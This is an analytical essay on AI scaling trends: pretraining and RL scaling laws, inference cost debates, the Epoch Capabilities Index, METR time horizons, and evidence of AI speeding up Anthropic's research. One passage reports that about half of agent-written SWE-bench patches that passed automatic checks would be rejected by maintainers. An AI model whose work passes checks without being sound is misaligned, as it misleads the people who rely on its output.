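Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the paper found that loss fell as a smooth power law in the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), the amount of training text and the compute. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) = 0.89).

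Kaplan's team recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this left large models short of data, and that parameters and training text should grow in proportion. Their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens, and a constant for the irreducible loss. With the paper's published constants, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a predicted loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it only to 1.75. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the returns still diminish.

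These laws predict loss, not the score on any particular task. Pretraining compute was still a convenient measure of scale, because it made up 90 to 99% of all training compute when officials drafted the EU AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

### The two o1 charts

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the reasoning model o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy counts only the model's first attempt at each problem (pass@1). One chart plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and unnumbered, but Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each covers a factor of about 100.

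| Relation | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Straight when | Effect of 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining law, 2020 | Loss | Pretraining compute | Both axes are logarithmic | Loss falls 11% |
| o1 in training | AIME accuracy, about 33% to 66% | RL compute | Only the horizontal axis is logarithmic | Accuracy rises about 16 points |
| o1 in use | AIME accuracy, about 20% to 80% | Inference compute | Only the horizontal axis is logarithmic | Accuracy rises about 30 points |

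Some people treated all this as one continuing trend. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Willison quotes, wrote after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, that reports that scaling had stalled were true only in a narrow sense. He thought the curve had, if anything, steepened, provided one also counted the compute used after training.

### Why the lines don't join

The o1 lines can't continue the pretraining line because no fixed rate converts a fall in loss into a rise in accuracy. OpenAI's models got much better at mathematics in 2024 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%. At 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, a model that starts at 20% would reach 100% after a 460-fold increase, so the line has to flatten before then.

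The horizontal axes don't match either. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and a developer raises RL compute from 0.01 units to 1. RL compute grows a hundredfold, but total training compute grows by about 1%. On a chart of total training compute, the gain in accuracy from RL would look like a vertical jump. Joining the o1 line to the end of the pretraining line would wrongly show total training compute growing a hundredfold.

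The user can choose how long a model works on each problem, so inference compute isn't a property of the trained model. Its cost also recurs with every question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that the logarithmic axis makes this cost easy to overlook. If an answer costs $1 at 20% accuracy, it costs $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%, though the line on the chart looks like steady progress.

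### Curves fitted to large RL runs

The o1 charts had too few points and too little labelling to support a scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the share solved, R, to the RL compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

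R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These are good forecasts, but they extend to only two to three times the compute used for fitting, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

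A factor of two is too narrow a range to tell an S-curve from a straight line. The table compares the two in an invented case with B = 1, where the straight line has the same slope as the S-curve at C_mid.

| RL compute ÷ C_mid | Share of total gain, S-curve | Share of total gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 108% |
| 100 | 99% | 165% |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in real models. They fitted both shapes to two RL runs, and the fits were nearly identical, with an average R² above 0.99. They then trained each model with almost twice the original compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for mathematics.

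Each ceiling also applies only to one model and one training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model also outperformed a smaller one using a sixth of the RL compute. A flat RL curve may therefore mean only that the method or the base model needs to change.

Tan and colleagues instead fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They call the quantity they plot "test loss", but it is the share of problems the model gets wrong, so their curves can't extend Kaplan's either. The fit to the smaller models predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but barely helped with code or science.

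The longest extrapolation comes from games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times as much compute as those the predictions were based on. Elo ratings, which score a player relative to others, were much more predictable than raw game scores. The players were not language models, but the result shows that how regular a trend is can depend heavily on the measure used.

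For language models, the number of attempts makes a similar difference. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem half of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 25.5% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) falls from almost 100% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, one model improved on both measures, with pass@1 rising from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore do more than make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve.

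### RL compute catches up with pretraining

RL compute grew quickly at first because developers started with little of it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

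Estimates of how much RL added to the training of early reasoning models vary. Epoch AI put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model comparable to o1, at about 20% of its pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for a related model, R1-Zero. Ord thinks RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models.

The table shows why the early growth was cheap. Pretraining compute stays at 100 units while RL compute rises tenfold in each row.

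| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 101 | 1.01-fold |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

At the rate on the o1 chart, the first three tenfold increases in RL compute would add about 50 points of accuracy, while total training compute only doubles. After that, RL compute can't keep growing much faster than the total, because raising its share from 50% to 90% would increase it only 1.8-fold, and only once. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute, and the accuracy gain that comes with it, would take 20 months instead of four.

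By late 2025, RL compute seems to have been well on its way to matching pretraining compute. A chart xAI published that July suggested that its Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) likens the resources now needed for frontier post-training to those needed for pretraining in early 2023.

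The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only compute. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, progress could stay fast after the growth in RL compute slows.

### Ord on the price of further gains

Ord also argues that RL compute is an inefficient way to improve performance. On the o1 charts, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this. Accuracy on a version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

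Ord then estimates what RL would have to do to match a full GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

1. Each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
2. Earlier studies suggest that it takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match that gain.
3. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

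Developers could afford the first millionfold increase in RL compute because it at most doubled the total cost of training. A second would multiply that total by about a million. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for at every use. In an early example, RL let a model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and the longer reasoning raised its score more than RL did at a fixed length.

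Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points from unlabelled charts. It also notes that Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though at much smaller scales. If the slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000, and matching a GPT generation would take 1,000 times as much instead of a million. Even a thousandfold increase would be expensive now, so Ord's broader point holds despite a large error in the estimate.

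### Greenblatt's reply on longer tasks

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replies that rising inference costs don't necessarily mean worse value, because models now take on longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. He would measure the cost of inference as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task.

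Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. A model that uses $1 of inference compute on a one-hour task costs 1% as much as the person. If its successor uses $10 of compute on a ten-hour task, inference compute has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 1% as much as the person. If the successor needs $10 of compute for the original one-hour task, it costs 10% as much. Greenblatt counts only the second case as inference scaling, because developers can't repeat it many times before the model costs more than a person.

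This is a better measure for judging whether AI is useful, but Greenblatt had little data to apply it to. The charts in the post use invented numbers, and Greenblatt only suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from spending a rising fraction of human cost on inference. Greenblatt concedes that winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably did depend on much more inference compute relative to human cost.

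The disagreement depends on whether costs grow faster than task length. If both double at the same rate, the fraction is constant and Greenblatt is right. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes Ord's finding as agents' costs possibly "growing even faster" than the length of their tasks. If that is correct, the fraction is rising at the frontier.

### The case for total effective compute

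Comparing the price of RL with the price of pretraining assumes that developers could choose either. If each makes the other more productive, the sensible axis is total compute, divided well. The best evidence for this comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, who trained small models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their law is

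R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

R is the puzzle score, L is the pretraining loss, C is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference level. The slope g rises with the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with model size, N. Better pretraining therefore raises both the score at a given level of RL compute and the gain from adding more RL compute.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of compute for RL rises with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. Frontier models are far larger, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the result fits well with the catch-up argument. In 2024 developers were probably using much less than the best share for RL, and raising it brought large gains for little extra compute. Once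 the share is close to the best one, total compute should be a better guide to progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also ties progress to compute. In its model, spending on compute drives improvements in algorithms too, so slower growth in compute would slow progress in proportion.

Analysts calculate "effective" compute by multiplying physical compute by an efficiency factor for better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this factor by how much less training compute a given capability needs. Estimates of how fast that factor grows differ widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year if the two multiply. *Catch up algorithmic progress might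 actually be 60 per year* suggests 60-fold a year, although a commenter objects that the result depends heavily on a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability.

The low estimate comes from small pretraining runs, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. But if physical compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 8-fold or 240-fold, depending on the estimate. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they infer efficiency from capability gains and then plot capability against effective compute, because the plot will show a smooth line whatever happened.

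### Evidence since late 2025

The falling price of a fixed capability is the clearest evidence against a lasting cost burden. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in tokens in about a year and a half to two years.

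Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. The falling price also helps only people who are satisfied with an older level of ability. Ord's argument is mostly about the frontier, where each new capability can still be expensive when it first appears. The price of computing may not keep falling, either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the cost of renting AI chips rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

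Ord's claim that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence has held up less well. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos is priced at about five times as much as its predecessor, from which Todd infers that it may be about five times as large. If Shen and colleagues' results hold at that scale, stronger base models should make RL more productive again, although the main capability measures don't yet show this.

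## Capability indices across the arrival of reasoning models

Unlike pretraining loss, two newer measures apply to finished models and so include the effects of RL. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on dozens of benchmarks, and METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. But the benchmarks also changed in those years, which could account for part of the faster rise.

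### How ECI joins benchmarks

Any one benchmark covers a limited range of ability, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

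Suppose an older benchmark and a newer one both have an α of 0.2, and one model scores 95% on the older and 12% on the newer. Reversing the formula with ln(score/(1 − score)) turns these scores into about 3 and −2. Dividing by α puts the model 15 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 25 points harder. A later model that scores 50% on the newer benchmark is then 10 points more capable than the first model. The later model would score 99% on the older benchmark, compared with the first model's 95%, so that benchmark could hardly have separated the two.

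The model that was tested on both benchmarks links them in the same way that an overlap period links two parts of a price index. There are many such models, and the fit estimates every C, D and α together from all the available scores. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 150 points isn't 15% more capable than one with 130, and ECI can't have a doubling time.

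### How METR fits a time horizon

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each model it then fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If logarithms are base 2, β is 1 and h is one hour, the model would complete 88% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks.

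This is ECI's curve with the logarithm of human working time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. The advantage is that the unit comes from outside AI. ECI's difficulty estimates depend on how other models performed, whereas people who have never seen a benchmark can understand an hour of human work.

The logarithm also affects the shape of the trend. In the METR results that Epoch AI republished, GPT-4 averages 36% on the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 averages 75%. Between the two, the time horizon grew from about 5 minutes to almost 5 hours. That is nearly six doublings, or one for every 7 percentage points. A steady rise in the share of completed tasks therefore looks like exponential growth in the time horizon, and a nearly straight ECI chart can show much the same progress as a steeply curving time-horizon chart.

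Long horizons are also very uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best ECI score so far, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The fit bends on 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Only 17 models set a record in those four years, so the 90% intervals are wide. They run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

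The same method, applied to METR's time horizons, gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's updated results, describes a larger change, from seven months in METR's original estimate to about 3.5 months for recent models.

In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI divided the record-setting models by type instead of by date.

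| Comparison | Slower rate, points per year | Faster rate, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 |

Epoch AI has since estimated the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Estimates of the recent rate are therefore fairly close, while estimates of the earlier rate depend more on the choice of models.

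The method partly explains why the bend comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, in September 2024. On the day of that release, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 points, and the line for other models is at 132.6. The reasoning line is steeper, and if we extend it backwards, it crosses the other in early February 2024. A fit that forces its two lines to meet can therefore put the bend months too early when the real change was a jump.

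However, progress seems to have picked up somewhat before September. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, much longer than any model since, as Epoch AI notes. In February 2024, Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, the best score of a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The figure of 6 points a year is an average of a flat year and a fast one. Some models in the fast year may have had more RL than their predecessors, even though they didn't reason at length before answering.

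### Forecasts from eight curves

A bend in a past trend is more convincing if including it also improves forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed a single bend at any date. The other five steepened gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers tested each curve by fitting it to the early data and predicting what followed, then added one more observation and repeated the test. They ranked the curves by their average error over the following six months,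 a period they had chosen in advance.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several of the gradually steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its size. The separate lines also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers divided the models into two groups after seeing how well reasoning models had done, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to do.

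WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast them best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The four measures also overlap. Epoch AI's published list of ECI benchmarks includes METR's time horizons, WeirdML and several of the tests in the mathematics index. Three measures that accelerate together are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

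All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL works best because a computer can check the answer and reward the model for being right. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's attempt to look beyond these fields. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

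Even in programming, a passing score can overstate a model's usefulness. METR's *Notes*, a page of rough research updates, describes a test of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in ECI. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic checks.

### A measurement explanation for both breaks

Critics of these measures think a change in the tests could have produced both breaks. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. On average, the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If developers train models for certain tasks and researchers then write more tests of those tasks, the index will rise faster even if the rate of progress on other tasks hasn't changed.

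ECI's formula allows benchmarks to differ in discrimination (α), but it has to estimate α from the same scores it uses to estimate capability. It also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. A different shape would barely change the order of the models, but it could change the distances between them, which determine whether there is a trend break.

We can roughly check how much the estimate of α matters. The fit includes a penalty that keeps the α values close together. Without it, the newer benchmarks look about twice as sharp as the older ones, rather than 1.5 times as sharp. If two is the correct ratio, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by a third (2/1.5 = 1.33). That would turn a true rate of 8.3 points a year into about 11, still well short of 15.5. This calculation covers only sharpness. If the newer benchmarks measure a different mix of abilities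 from the older ones, no value of α can correct for it.

METR's suite also combines different kinds of tasks. Roughly the shortest quarter are single steps in software work, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and most of the rest are longer jobs from a collection called HCAST. A long job resembles a chain of short steps, so small gains on each step compound. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes 36% of such jobs (0.95²⁰). At 97% per step it finishes 54%. Progress could therefore seem to accelerate when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, even if they improve steadily on single steps.

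METR's fit uses the same steepness for short and long tasks, so passing more short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every short task it failed, its time horizon would be about a quarter shorter. The extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would drop to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

The critics are right that neither measure has a natural unit of capability. Whether the speed-up on long tasks is an illusion depends on what the measure is for. The speed-up could mislead a researcher who wants to know how fast some underlying ability is growing. But a company that hands whole jobs to a model really does get 54 finished jobs out of 100 instead of 36.

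The dates also fit the explanation poorly. GPT-4 averaged 36% on METR's tasks in March 2023, which suggests it could already do the short ones 19 months before the October 2024 break.

### Comparing models directly

Raw scores on a fixed set of tasks avoid most of these problems, because they need no fitted curve and no new benchmarks. On METR's suite, GPT-4 averaged 36% and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 41%, a gain of 5 points in 20 months. Five months later, OpenAI's o3 averaged 65%. Both gains seem to come from the longer tasks, so the join between SWAA and HCAST can't easily explain why the second was larger. GPT-4o wasn't OpenAI's strongest model by then, which exaggerates the contrast, but o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model, had scored only 49%.

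Comparing GPT-4o with o3 also helps separate the effects of pretraining from those of what came after it. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, but gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149. Epoch AI's newer scores put the gap at 18 points. At the pace before April 2024, that gain would have taken more than two years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. Better text prediction can't explain the gain, and Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

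Epoch AI has also estimated how much extra training compute would bring the same improvement as reasoning training. Its central estimate is about tenfold, both for GPT-4o and its reasoning counterparts and for Anthropic's Claude models. The range is 1 to 100 times, where 1 would mean that reasoning training brought no improvement. The central estimate is consistent with a large one-off gain followed by fast growth while RL compute caught up with pretraining.

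Ivanov's regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models separates gains in pretraining from other gains:

ECI = a + b × (pretraining loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models. The remaining gain of about 6.4 points a year, attributed to better pretraining, is close to the 6 points a year gained by older non-reasoning models. The match may be a coincidence, because those older models included closed ones and had also improved through post-training.

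Ivanov's regression can't show when a break occurred, since all 19 models come from the reasoning era. The coefficient on release date also reflects anything else that improved over those 18 months, including training aimed at the benchmarks in ECI. But the regression supports the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, using more models, from several developers.

The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but neither ECI nor MCI, METR's own capability index, departed from its trend. According to Techkoll, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with a much better base could then still gain less than expected, because it made poorer use of a long answer. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

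These comparisons make it unlikely that measurement accounts for the whole break in 2024. Reasoning models improved at coding and mathematics much faster than their predecessors had. The size of the difference is less certain, because every figure in points per year depends on ECI's scale.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as separate lines

ECI's frontier is the best score from any company, so it can steepen even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company gains 6 points a year and another starts lower but gains 14. The frontier rises by 6 points a year until the second company overtakes the first, and by 14 points a year after that.

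Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that the industry's capability trend also combines the records of separate companies, and that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores in the table are broadly consistent with this.

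| Company | From | To | Gain in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 13.6 | 37 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 19.0 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 20.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15.6 | 22 |

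OpenAI's index scores follow two trend lines, with a jump between them when the first reasoning models arrived. The jump was almost as large as the following year's gain. The later line rises 14 points a year if it ends with GPT-5.5 Pro, but 12 if it ends with the standard GPT-5.5, released the same day.

Anthropic had no comparable jump in the autumn of 2024. Its models gained about 15 points in the year to February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their gains then slowed to about 9 points a year until September, so part of the acceleration in late 2025 was a recovery from a slow half-year. Claude Fable 5 also scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. If the last row ended with Opus 4.8, the rate would be 16 points a year instead of 22.

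The company records support a real change in 2024, because the trend changes even among OpenAI's models alone. They also give reason not to treat the industry's 14 to 17 points a year as the normal pace of a single developer. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic went from 3 points behind the leader to slightly ahead. A company that is catching up can gain faster than the frontier for a while, partly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

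### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR used access to internal information to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

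The public scores give some support to the first conclusion. The earlier period nearly matches the one from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic's models gained 13 points a year. The later rate is 1.7 times as high if we end with Claude Fable 5, and 1.4 times if we end with Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Both ratios fall within METR's interval but below its central estimate. METR may have had better evidence, because it could see non-public information.

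The second conclusion is much harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. ECI scores can show that a company's models are improving faster, but more compute, better training data or a recovery from a slow period could produce the same curve as AI-assisted research. Separating these causes would require records of how Anthropic's researchers used their time and computing power, which outsiders don't have.
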